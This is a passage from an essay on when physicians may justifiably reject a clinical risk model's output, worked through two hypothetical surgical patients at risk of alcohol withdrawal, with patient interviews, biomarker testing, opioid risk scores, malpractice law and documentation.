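*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* goes further and argues, drawing on Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, that physicians should not only consider patients' preferences but also treat patients as "fellow workers" in interpreting a model's output. This is ambitious, and many patients won't want to do it. But B may well know something about her abnormal blood tests that her physician doesn't know and the model's inputs don't include.

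The duty to check a reason with the patient covers only claims about the patient's body, behaviour and wishes. Patients can't say whether a model works on emergency admissions, or whether its developers should have predicted illness instead of cost.

Asking the patient could damage trust, but acting on an unspoken belief is riskier. If the physician gives A preventive sedatives without talking to him first, A will eventually ask what they are for and learn that the physician had decided he was a heavy drinker.

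### When asking has to wait

If a man arrives unconscious and bleeding, the team should act on its best estimate and ask him about his drinking when he wakes up. A confused patient may give unreliable answers, but confusion often comes and goes, and many people with dementia can still say whether they drink. The physician can also ask relatives whether there is anything the team should know before the operation, which doesn't reveal what she suspects.

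A woman whose violent partner is in the room may deny anything he would punish her for, and an honest answer could put her at risk at home. A relative who is interpreting can create the same problem. Clinics can reduce it by seeing every patient alone for part of the visit, so that nobody has to explain why a particular partner must leave. If the physician can't see the patient alone, the physician should ask later.

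The law can also make an honest answer harmful to the patient, as it did for pregnant women in Florida whose health workers had to report drug use. If the physician might have to report the answer, the patient should know that before giving it.

### The conversation, step by step

Once the two of them are alone, the physician should ask permission to raise a personal subject. Patients may care a lot about who raises it. For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (2022), Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues interviewed 62 patients in three American health systems about models that predict suicide attempts. The patients strongly preferred to discuss suicide with a mental health professional who was trained in the subject and whom they already knew. Some preferred to be contacted first by email, which gave them time to think. An anaesthetist who has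 never met Patient A might therefore do well to involve the patient's family doctor.

The physician should then explain why she is asking. For example, she could say, "Stopping alcohol suddenly can be dangerous after an operation, and we can prevent most of the trouble if we know beforehand," so that the patient knows what he gains from an honest answer. She should also say who will see the answer, without promising secrecy she can't provide, because many patients withhold things to keep them out of the record.

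The physician should ask A the same question, in the same words, that she asks every surgical patient. "How many days a week do you have a drink?" is easier to answer honestly than "You're not a drinker, are you?", which forces a heavy drinker to contradict his doctor. For the same reason, she should ask before saying what she believes. If her information came from A's wife in the corridor, asking every patient the same question also lets her raise the subject without exposing the wife.

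She should explain what the model predicted only after that. For B, she might say that about 8 of every 100 patients with similar records would have withdrawal if the hospital did nothing, and that alcohol is a common cause of blood test results like hers but not the only one. This invites B to suggest another cause without accusing her of anything.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians do no wrong by not telling patients that they use machine learning. If a model is unreliable, he says, the hospital should fix it or stop using it, and telling patients about the risk may only help the hospital avoid blame. He also points out that nobody expects clinicians to warn patients about their own biases.

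Hatherley is right that a warning doesn't repair a bad model, but he is discussing the routine use of decision support, not a physician's decision to reject a valid output. B's physician has a credible estimate that B's risk is 8% and plans to act as if it were lower. B could be seriously harmed if that is a mistake, so B should know the estimate exists, just as she should know about a worrying scan that her physician thinks is a false alarm.

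There is little evidence on how patients react to hearing their score. When Yarborough and colleagues interviewed patients about models that predict suicide risk, 42 of 62 first responded favourably to the idea. But 13 feared that a high score could lead to coercive treatment, and some of those who worried had already been forcibly hospitalised or visited by police. Two of the health systems were using a model at the time, but clinicians there deliberately didn't mention it to patients. The interviews therefore show what patients think of such models, but not how they feel when a physician tells them their own score.

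The physician should then say what she doubts and what she proposes to do. B's physician might say, "I don't think you drink much, so I'm inclined to leave out the preventive drugs. If I'm wrong, you could become very ill." A patient who has just denied drinking may reconsider when she hears that she might not get the drugs because of her answer. The physician should then ask what the patient thinks. A may say that he drank heavily last year but stopped in March, which would change the estimate again.

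### Which ways of asking get honest answers

Well-worded questions help less than one might hope. AUDIT-C is a validated questionnaire with three questions: how often someone drinks, how much on a typical day, and how often they have six or more drinks at once. *The AUDIT Alcohol Consumption Questions* (Kristen Bush and colleagues, 1998) tested it on male veterans. Of those with heavy drinking or an active alcohol disorder, 86% scored four or more out of 12, and 72% of the others scored lower. But the men were answering researchers, and patients may answer their own physician less openly.

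*Quality Concerns with Routine Alcohol Screening in VA Clinical Settings* (Katharine Bradley and colleagues, 2011) compared the results of routine AUDIT-C alcohol screening in US veterans' clinics with the same 6,861 patients' answers to a postal survey. About 11% screened positive by post, but fewer than 6% did in the clinic. The clinics had missed 61% of those who screened positive by post.

The questions were the same, so the difference presumably lay in how staff asked them and who was listening. For *Factors Underlying Quality Problems with Alcohol Screening* (2015), Emily Williams and colleagues observed staff in several of these clinics. Staff often didn't read the questions as written, and sometimes assumed or suggested the answer. If a nurse asks, "You don't drink much, do you?", a validated questionnaire loses much of its value.

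Letting patients fill in the answers themselves seems to help. *New Strategies to Detect Alcohol Use Disorders in the Preoperative Assessment Clinic of a German University Hospital* (Maria Kip and colleagues, 2008) covered more than 1,500 patients awaiting surgery, so it is close to the cases of A and B. Anaesthetists identified an alcohol problem in about 7% of them. A longer version of the questionnaire, which patients completed on a computer, identified a problem in about 18%. The computer version differed from the anaesthetists' interview in several ways, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase came from privacy and how much from better questions.

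An experiment with American teenagers isolates the effect of the computer more clearly. In *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence* (Charles Turner and colleagues, 1998), about 1,700 boys and young men aged 15 to 19 were randomly assigned to answer the same questions on paper or on a computer that read them aloud through headphones. In the computer group, 5.5% reported sex with another male, compared with 1.5% in the paper group. Reports of injecting drugs were also at least three times as common in the computer group. Both groups answered in private, so the computer must have had some further effect, perhaps because other people can read a written page more easily.

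The effect is usually smaller. *Disclosure of Sensitive Behaviors across Self-Administered Survey Modes* (Timo Gnambs and Kai Kaspar, 2015) pooled 460 comparisons involving more than 125,000 people. People admitted to more on computers than on paper, most clearly for highly sensitive behaviours. But *Does the Computer Make a Difference?* (Harvey Skinner and Barbara Allen, 1983) found no important differences between a computer, a paper form and an interview among 150 people seeking help with alcohol. They had already admitted the problem by coming, so they had less to hide.

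These studies mostly count how many people admit to something, without checking whether it is true. Some teenagers may have exaggerated for fun, although surgical patients have little reason to invent a drinking problem. On this evidence, a surgical clinic should have every patient complete the questionnaire alone on a tablet, and the physician should then discuss the answers with them in person.

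### What a denial is worth

Suppose that 40% of heavy drinkers admit it when their physician asks, and nobody admits it falsely. That share is close to the one in the veterans' clinics, which identified 39% of the patients who screened positive by post.

Of 100 patients with B's record, 50 drink heavily. Twenty of them admit it and 30 deny it. The other 50 patients all truthfully deny it, so 30 of the 80 denials (37.5%) are false. B's risk after a denial is therefore 0.375 × 14% + 0.625 × 2% = 6.5%. A's record gives a 10% chance of heavy drinking, and by the same calculation a denial lowers his risk from 2% to 1.6%.

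| Patient | Risk before asking | Risk after an admission | Risk after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 11% | 1.6% |
| B | 8% | 14% | 6.5% |

If A admits to drinking heavily, his physician should change the decision at once and give him preventive care. Asking 1,000 patients with his record would reveal 40 heavy drinkers, four or five of whom would otherwise have had withdrawal without preventive care. If B denies drinking heavily, her risk of withdrawal is 6.5%, still above the 5% threshold, so her physician should still give her preventive care.

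A denial alone would justify rejecting B's output only if asking revealed at least two thirds of heavy drinkers. At two thirds, about 33 of the 50 would admit it and 17 would deny it, so a quarter of the 67 denials would be false and her risk would be exactly 5%. A negative AUDIT-C would lower her risk to about 4% if the test were as accurate as Bush and colleagues measured, but it would not be enough at the detection rate of the veterans' clinics. Whether B's physician may believe her answer can therefore depend on how the clinic asks its questions.

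B's denial doesn't independently confirm the physician's lack of suspicion if the physician based it on how B talks about herself. Even if the two were independent, they wouldn't lower B's risk enough. The lack of suspicion has a likelihood ratio of 0.74 in Vinson and colleagues' study and the denial has a ratio of 0.6, which together lower the risk only to 5.7%.

A denial may also not outweigh a good reason for suspicion. Suppose A's physician suspects that he drinks heavily, and her suspicion is as informative as those in the same study. The chance that he does is then 60%. If he denies it, the chance falls to 47% and his risk of withdrawal falls to 5.7%. She still has grounds to offer preventive care, but only just. If she treated him last year for a fall while drunk, and he now says he has never touched alcohol, his denial should hardly reassure her.

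### Explaining B's blood tests

B can help most by offering another explanation for her abnormal blood tests. In the earlier example, a medicine had disturbed the tests, and that explanation was enough by itself to justify rejecting the model's output. A weaker explanation can help justify rejection when combined with a denial.

Suppose B says another hospital diagnosed her with an underactive thyroid, which can also disturb liver tests and enlarge red blood cells. Suppose also that, among patients with her record, this diagnosis is a third as common in heavy drinkers as in the others. The diagnosis would then lower the chance that she drinks heavily from 50% to 25%, and her risk to exactly 5%. Her denial would lower these further, to about 17% and 4%. Her physician could then reasonably withhold the sedatives.

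The physician must be able to check the patient's explanation, because a patient who is hiding heavy drinking may also invent a thyroid problem. That explanation would be no more informative than the denial of drinking. A letter from the other hospital or a repeat thyroid test would settle whether the thyroid problem is real.

Another option is a blood test for phosphatidylethanol (PEth), a substance that forms in the blood only when alcohol is present. Laboratories can usually detect it for two to four weeks after heavy drinking. *Validation of Blood Phosphatidylethanol as an Alcohol Consumption Biomarker in Patients with Chronic Liver Disease* (Scott Stewart and colleagues, 2014) found that, at a cutoff of 80 nanograms per millilitre, the test detected 91% of patients who averaged at least four drinks a day and was negative in 77% of the others.

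If those figures hold for patients with B's record, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.12. After B's denial, a negative result would lower her risk from 6.5% to 2.8%, and a positive result would raise it to about 10%. A's physician suspects him of drinking, which he denies. A negative result would lower his risk from 5.7% to about 2%, and his physician could drop her objection to the model's output.

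Patients with liver disease are a better guide to B than healthy volunteers, because their ordinary blood tests are often abnormal too. But the researchers learned how much the patients drank largely by asking them, so some of the apparent false positives may have been people who drank more than they said. In that case, a positive result is stronger evidence of drinking than these figures suggest. A patient who stopped drinking five weeks before the operation may test negative, but he is also past the danger of withdrawal.

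B has to agree to the PEth test. Her physician should explain what it measures, where the result will go and what will happen if she refuses. Adding it to her routine blood tests without telling her might give the right answer about her drinking, but she would then have good reason to hide more from physicians.

### When a score counts for more than the patient's word

American prescribers already have software that produces risk scores, which can conflict with what a patient tells them. States keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and a commercial system called NarxCare uses such records to score patients' risk of misuse. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, lists some of the factors that reportedly raise a score, such as using several prescribers, travelling a long way to a pharmacy, and having a history of sexual abuse. The company behind NarxCare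 keeps the details secret and says the scores should not be the sole reason to provide or refuse a drug.

In July 2020 an American hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still in severe pain. A staff member told her that she probably didn't know how high some of her risk scores were. Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case in *Wired* in 2021 (*The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?*), wrote that the scores were likely high because vets had prescribed controlled drugs for Kathryn's sick pets and the prescriptions appeared under her name.

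The hospital followed a score it should have rejected. Kathryn was better placed than anyone else involved to spot the error, and a short conversation with her could have supplied the reason to reject the score. A physician could have asked, "Your record lists sedatives and opioids from several prescribers. Do you know why?" She could have answered immediately, and the hospital could have confirmed her answer by phoning the vet.

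Other patients may not know which entry to dispute. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a 34-year-old woman with several painful conditions who was convinced that her surgeries and the many doctors she had seen had counted against her. She may be right, but neither she nor a reader can tell without an explanation of the score.

Pozzi thinks Kathryn also suffered a wrong that better pain relief wouldn't have repaired. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for giving someone's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice. According to Pozzi, physicians treat the opioid score as a sign of how trustworthy the patient is. If so, a high score makes physicians less likely to believe the patient when she objects to it, and she has no way to correct the score. A single fair-minded physician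 may be unable to help, because physicians can't see how the software calculated the score and may face legal trouble for prescribing too much.

Pozzi says that a physician with valid reasons to distrust a patient may disregard the patient's testimony. In a reply to her paper, Burns describes the prescriber's practical problem of balancing a high risk score against a patient who says the opposite.

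Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, argues that critics need more evidence before alleging this kind of injustice. On Fricker's account, it occurs only if the physician discounts the patient's word because of prejudice, and critics often assume the prejudice without demonstrating it. A physician who trusts computers too much makes a mistake, but it isn't clearly an injustice in Fricker's sense. Hummel also argues that good evidence can justify giving someone's word less credit. If an accurate, validated model predicts addiction better than patients do, relying on the model may wrong nobody.

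He nevertheless accepts the charge against NarxCare because its accuracy is poor. In a validation study he cites, patients whom one of its scores wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. A rival opioid score from Epic, a large maker of medical record software, may be no better. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports discouraging results from the first outside evaluation of that score. Neither product's scores have been shown to be valid in the sense needed here, so a physician has much less reason to defer to them than to the withdrawal model.

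Patient B's physician still thinks there is a 37.5% chance she drinks heavily after she denies it. By Hummel's standard, that isn't prejudice if the estimate follows from how often patients with her record falsely deny heavy drinking, and if the physician treats all such patients the same way. It would be prejudice if the physician believed lawyers' denials but doubted builders' without evidence that builders with the same record lie more often. A hospital could check for this by counting whose denials lead to a request for a blood test.

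Hummel acknowledges that the demand for evidence has a limit. People with fibromyalgia, for example, have pain that standard tests can't confirm. If a hospital accepts only test results as evidence, these patients can't prove that anyone has wrongly disbelieved them. He also mentions that an accurate model could support a patient whom physicians would otherwise doubt.

### Software that checks the patient's account

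Researchers have built models that infer smoking from a voice recording or a retinal photograph. In *The doctor will polygraph you now*, Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues (2024) worry that hospitals or insurers will use such models to check what patients say about themselves. They tested how language models would handle a conflict between what the patient says and the data.

The team took voice recordings from 17 patients with disordered voices who had never smoked, and used software to generate 51 similar sets of voice measurements. It then asked ten language models whether each imaginary patient was a smoker, given the measurements and the patient's statement that they had never smoked. In some versions, the team added that another AI system had found a 95% probability of smoking. Nine of the ten models then favoured the data and the AI's finding over the patient's statement in over 90% of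 cases. GPT-4 went from always favouring the patient's statement to never favouring it.

Telling the models about the patients' throat and lung diseases, which could explain the abnormal voices, sometimes helped when the models had only the voice measurements. It usually made little difference when they also had the AI prediction.

The test was harsh because the researchers chose the most abnormal voices and made the imaginary AI prediction wrong every time. Nobody in the experiment lied about smoking. A reader who believed the 95% would be right to doubt the patient, but the prompt also said that only 65% to 72% of the people the detector had identified as smokers were smokers, which should have cast doubt on the 95%. The language models date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but the result is still a good reason not to let a language model decide whether B is telling the truth.

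Anibal and colleagues also object to the practice itself, because checking what a patient has just said implies that she is forgetful or dishonest, and a patient who feels insulted may conceal more next time. They think anyone who wants to do the checking must therefore show that it substantially benefits the patient, for example by avoiding a drug that could be dangerous for her. They would also require her explicit consent, a right to choose an ordinary assessment instead, and a chance to see a clinician she trusts if the software disagrees with her.

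A PEth test also checks the patient's account, so the objection applies to it. B's test can meet their conditions if it protects her from withdrawal or needless sedatives and she is free to refuse it. The test would also be less insulting if the hospital offered it to everyone with unexplained blood results before asking about alcohol, since B's answer would then not be the reason for testing her.

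### Frightening a patient into the truth

In *Dr AI will see you now*, Ronald Dworkin describes a rougher method from his career as an anaesthetist. A patient with a history of drug abuse denied using cocaine in the previous 24 hours. Recent use can make an anaesthetic dangerous, and Dworkin suspected the man was lying. Dworkin told him he would die if he was lying. The man turned pale and admitted he had taken cocaine a few hours earlier.

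Dworkin presents this as an example of judgment that AI lacks. His suspicion was correct, and it uncovered the kind of fact that a model working from the record would miss. But the record presumably contained the history of drug abuse, which would have made anyone suspicious. Dworkin also doesn't say how often he had frightened patients who were telling the truth, and one success can't show that the method works.

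The physician usefully told the patient that cocaine mattered for the anaesthetic, but he could have said so without the threat: "If you've had cocaine today, some of the drugs I use could stop your heart. I can change the plan or wait, but only if I know." This is also frightening, but it is accurate and gives the patient a safe way to change his answer. Telling the patient that he would die overstated the risk. If the patient later learned that, he would have less reason to believe the next warning.

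Dworkin's blunt warning was justified because the operation was about to start, leaving little time for tact, and an undisclosed dose of cocaine could have killed the patient. If the patient had still denied taking it, the anaesthetist could have offered a urine test or, if the operation could wait, postponed it. For planned surgery, where the physician has days or weeks, I see no good argument for scaring the patient.

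### If the three still disagree

Even after a careful conversation, the patient and the physician may disagree with each other or with the model's output. The physician should first establish whether the disagreement is about the facts or the treatment. B may accept that her risk is 6.5% and still refuse sedatives because she hates how they make her feel. If she understands the danger and is capable of deciding, she may refuse, and nobody has to prove whether she drinks.

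If the physician and patient disagree about the facts, offering a treatment that is safe whichever of them is right is often better than arguing further. Suppose B denies drinking, has no other explanation for her blood tests and refuses the PEth test. Her physician should still offer preventive care, and can truthfully say that the hospital offers it to everyone with blood results like hers. B can accept it without admitting that she drinks. If she declines the drugs, nurses can check her regularly for early signs of withdrawal and treat her if they appear.

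A's case is harder because his denial is consistent with the model's output and only the physician objects. If she saw him drunk last year, she has a fact that the model lacks and a reason to doubt his denial, so she should offer preventive care and tell him why. If she has only a vague impression, she should accept his denial and the model's 2%. She can still ask the nurses to watch for withdrawal, which takes little effort and does him no harm if she is wrong. A second opinion may help if another clinician could examine the disputed fact.

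Whatever the physician decides, she shouldn't make other care depend on the patient agreeing with her. Cancelling B's operation because she won't admit to drinking, or refusing A pain relief because his story doesn't match the record, would punish a patient for a disagreement in which the physician may be wrong. It would also teach both patients to say as little as possible at the next hospital.

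## What must a physician who rejects an output be able to show?

Suppose Patient B's physician withholds the preventive drugs, and B goes into withdrawal two nights after her operation. B may sue, and the hospital will want to know why the physician rejected a valid model's estimate of an 8% risk. The physician has to show that the decision was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time. The withdrawal doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If B denied heavy drinking and a letter confirmed her thyroid problem, her risk was about 4%, so about 4 of every 100 such patients would go into withdrawal even after a sensible decision.

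### What an English court would ask

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the *Bolam* test, which English judges would apply: doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The test comes from a 1957 case about a patient who was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy. Staff had not given him relaxant drugs or held him down. Doctors disagreed at the time about these precautions, and the court found no negligence.

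In *Bolitho* (1997), the court made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis. The defendants won that case too, but judges have since used the test against doctors. In *Marriott* (1999), the court found it indefensible not to refer a patient for available tests, even though serious harm was unlikely.

B's physician would therefore need other responsible doctors to say they might have withheld the drugs, and their reasoning would have to be sound. A confirmed thyroid diagnosis and a careful conversation about alcohol would probably be enough, but a firm belief that B "is not a drinker" probably wouldn't, because an expert who defended it would have to explain away the blood tests.

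The patient has to prove negligence, so strictly speaking the physician doesn't have to prove anything. But judges rely heavily on clinical guidelines, and Berz notes that they may find against a doctor who departed from an established protocol without explanation. Doctors in England must also tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. B could argue that an 8% risk of withdrawal was one of them, so telling her about the estimate protects both her and the physician.

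### Whether greater accuracy changes the test

Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law would require the use of machines in some areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably better than people. They feared that doctors would then rely on machines too much, and they wanted the law to keep physicians meaningfully involved.

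Berz argues that accuracy alone creates no duty to follow a model. A model that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do poorly for patients with rare conditions or from minority groups even if it does well on average. She thinks a duty could arise only if regulators have approved the model, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand its limits and the reasons for a particular output.

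Once those conditions hold, a doctor who rejects the output needs a good explanation. For example, the patient may differ from those the tool was designed for, or may have made an informed refusal. Berz says "mere unease" would not be enough.

These positions are closer than they seem. Berz accepts that if doctors generally come to rely on a tool, they will have to justify departing from it under the ordinary *Bolam* test. NICE is unlikely to endorse an inaccurate tool, so accuracy still matters, but an institution checks it before any individual doctor has to act on the tool's output. This arrangement seems right, since few physicians could validate a model themselves.

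Her demand for an explanation of each output is harder to defend, because explanations helped clinicians so little in the *JAMA* experiment. Evidence that the model is well calibrated for patients like B would be a better reason to expect her physician to take its 8% seriously.

Doctors can also be negligent when they follow a model. Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour. A doctor who stops investigating because of that result may be liable if other findings pointed to a tumour, or if the tool was not meant for such a complex case.

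In the United States, a jury usually decides whether care was reasonable, after hearing from experts hired by each side. Some states compare the physician's care with customary practice, and others with what a reasonable physician would do. In Germany, judges rely mainly on a medical expert appointed by the court. So far, too few cases have involved medical AI to show how courts in either country will treat a physician's rejection of a model's output.

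### The power to disregard an output

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lets the people overseeing a high-risk system reject an output or decide not to use the system at all. They must also be able to stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. AI in medical devices counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

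The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance says people should remain in control of medical decisions. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles call for physicians to intervene at specified points, and earlier when the possible harm is greater. Neither document tells a physician when a rejection is justified, a complaint Pozzi and colleagues make about such guidelines.

American physicians also can't assume that following a model is always legally safe. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) describes a 2024 federal rule that bars providers who receive federal money from discriminating through clinical algorithms. When the health department proposed the rule, it said providers could be liable for decisions they made by relying on someone else's algorithm. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use traits such as race,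 as the Atrius HIV model does, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule remains in force, although a 2025 executive order told agencies to give less priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects.

### How jurors judge a rejection

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which American adults judged a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The physician either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every case. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

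Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German groups (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians in these groups stood in for the experts whom German courts appoint. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who judged | Standard dose advised: accepted | Standard dose advised: rejected | Unusual dose advised: accepted | Unusual dose advised: rejected |
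|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults (2020) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults (later study) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All four groups rated the physician lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But the physician who rejected it gave five times the usual dose, and so departed from ordinary practice as well as from the AI's advice. When the AI advised the unusual dose, rejecting it in favor of the usual one made little difference to the ratings, so giving standard care did not clearly protect the physician.

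The penalty for rejecting standard advice was also much smaller among Americans in the later study, at 0.71 points compared with 1.90 in the earlier one. Public attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed. Nearly half of the Americans recruited for the later study did not finish it or failed its attention checks.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that accepting and rejecting unusual advice looked equally reasonable. Their test was fairly loose because it allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. For the Americans, that is about 0.8 points, more than the 0.71-point penalty the researchers treat as important. But the observed differences were smaller, at 0.28 points or less in all three groups.

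If a hospital routinely gives preventive care to patients whose predicted risk is above 5%, patient B's physician is rejecting advice to give standard care, the choice that jurors judged most harshly. Patient A's physician also departs from the model's advice, but by taking an extra precaution, and the experiments don't show how jurors would judge that.

Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI flags something they miss. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults an account of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells such software, reports that 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI had flagged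 the abnormality. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

Jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This is sensible, because even a radiologist who reads every scan correctly has to reject the AI's false alarms. A hospital that wants to defend its radiologists should therefore record the system's error rates.

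Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after two reviews, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. The researchers did not ask jurors why, but a second look may have seemed more careful.

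None of these experiments varied the physician's reason for rejecting the AI's advice, so they don't show how much a good reason would help. The participants also didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear from opposing experts. In the chemotherapy experiments, every physician who rejected the advice had a patient who came to harm. Patients whose physicians were right to reject an output rarely have cause to sue.

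### Pressure to agree, or to switch the tool off

A physician's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed and how likely a harmed patient is to win a lawsuit. Suppose a physician thinks that following an AI's advice carries an 8% risk of harm and rejecting it carries a 6% risk, and that a harmed patient would win 50% of the time if the physician had followed the advice and 75% of the time if the physician had rejected it. The physician's risk of losing a case is then 4% after following the advice (0.08 × 0.50) and 4.5% after rejecting it (0.06 × 0.75), so rejecting the advice is safer for the patient but slightly increases the physician's legal risk.

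The numbers are invented, but they show how a physician could be tempted to follow advice they think is wrong. To make rejection legally safer as well, the physician would have to bring the risk of harm below about 5.3%.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, say that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks", who take the blame for developers' and hospitals' choices. In their project, British clinicians used simulated AI tools in mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth, with actors as patients. Both groups worried about disagreements between the clinician and the AI, and expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A patient panel that had reviewed the scenarios beforehand said such a disagreement would make them lose confidence.

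Lawton and colleagues think the greatest threat to medical AI is that clinicians will stop using it. A physician who never sees an output hasn't rejected it, but never having seen it is a poor defence if competent physicians generally use the tool.

Luan and colleagues use a theoretical model to show that liability for unequal performance could also lead physicians to avoid AI for particular patients. Suppose a physician is 70% sure which of two treatments is right, and an AI is correct 80% of the time. Following the AI raises the chance of the right treatment by 10 percentage points. But suppose the AI is less accurate for this patient's group than for others, so the physician faces a penalty for following it when it is wrong. If that penalty equals 60% of the treatment's value to the patient, the expected penalty is 0.20 × 60, or 12 points, which exceeds the 10-point gain. The physician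 then does better by not consulting the AI, and the patient the rule was meant to protect is less likely to get the right treatment.

In this theory, stronger liability can eventually reverse the effect by pushing the developer to improve the AI for the disadvantaged group. Requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, because the developer may meet the requirement largely by making the AI less accurate for the group it served better. These results don't show how often physicians avoid AI for such reasons in practice.

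### What to write down

A good record lets someone else reconstruct the decision. B's physician could write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | 8% risk of alcohol withdrawal; hospital gives preventive care above 5%. Model version, date and time. |
| Reason | Underactive thyroid may explain the abnormal blood tests. The model does not use this diagnosis. |
| Check | Asked B about alcohol in private; she reports drinking rarely. Letter from the other hospital confirms the diagnosis. |
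| Action | Revised estimate about 4%. Told B about both estimates and agreed to leave out the sedatives. Nurses will check for early signs of withdrawal. |
| Follow-up | No withdrawal by discharge (added later). |

The physician should complete the first four rows before knowing what happens to B, because anyone can think of a good reason afterwards. The entry can be short. A physician who has only an impression should write that down, since inventing a firmer reason would mislead the court and the hospital.

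Berz warns that missing records can count against the side that should have kept them. In *Keefe*, an employer had not taken the noise measurements the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the employee's evidence. But in *Shawe-Lincoln*, a judge refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. Hospitals that use opaque models should therefore save the output and a note of how the physician interpreted it.

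The AI Act will require hospitals to keep automatic logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. That is too short for this purpose, because an English patient usually has three years to sue. The hospital should copy the output into the patient's record.

### When the reason is a secret

Patient A's physician has a harder problem, because her reason for rejecting his 2% is that he drinks heavily. He may have told her only after she agreed to be discreet. A full written explanation protects her in court and informs the nurses, but it also lets other clinicians, and perhaps his family, read about his drinking.

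She can't keep it entirely secret and still give him safe care. The nurses need to know they are watching for alcohol withdrawal, and anyone familiar with the drugs on his chart may guess. She should tell him this before he decides whether to accept preventive care. She shouldn't invent another reason for the sedatives, because a false entry such as "anxiety" could mislead the next physician and would badly damage her credibility in court.

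The wording of the disclosure can make it more or less harmful. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021) examined 600 notes by 138 physicians at one American clinic. Some physicians cast doubt on patients with words such as "claims" and "insists", or put a patient's own account in quotation marks for no medical reason. Others described the same kind of behaviour without blame, for example by explaining that a patient had stopped her iron tablets because they made her constipated.

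Such wording can affect treatment. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians read one of two notes about a patient with sickle cell disease, a painful blood disorder. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but physicians who read the stigmatising one chose less pain relief.

*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) found stigmatising terms in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes. After adjustment for other factors, the rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers counted 3,478 uses of "abuse", a term on their list, in the notes of patients with substance use disorders, yet classed only 209 of those notes as containing any stigmatising language.

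American patients now have a right to see most of their notes, and Himmelstein and colleagues report that about 60% of those offered access have looked at least once. A's physician should therefore write only what she could read aloud to him. "Admits to alcohol abuse but insists he can stop" could become "Reports drinking about a bottle of spirits a day; last drink on Monday evening," which is kinder and more useful to the anaesthetist. If he denies drinking, she can write "I treated him for a fall in March, when he was intoxicated. Today he reports no alcohol," without commenting on his honesty.

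Software cannot yet reliably detect stigmatising wording. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* (Xavier, Carrington and Lambert, 2026) tested two small language models on 3,643 notes. The most accurate set-up flagged 94.1% of the stigmatising notes but also 52.6% of the others. Larger models may do better, but a physician can usually correct the wording herself by replacing "refused" with "declined" and giving the patient's reason.

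A hospital can also limit who sees the entry. The main note might say only "Alcohol withdrawal precautions; details in restricted note", which still reveals that alcohol is involved, but not how much A drinks or what happened in March. Only the team treating him could open the history, and the system would record everyone who did. If a relative can log in to his online record, the physician should ask whether to hide the entry there. But a restricted note may be unavailable in an emergency at another hospital, and a model that can't read it will make the same prediction about him next time.

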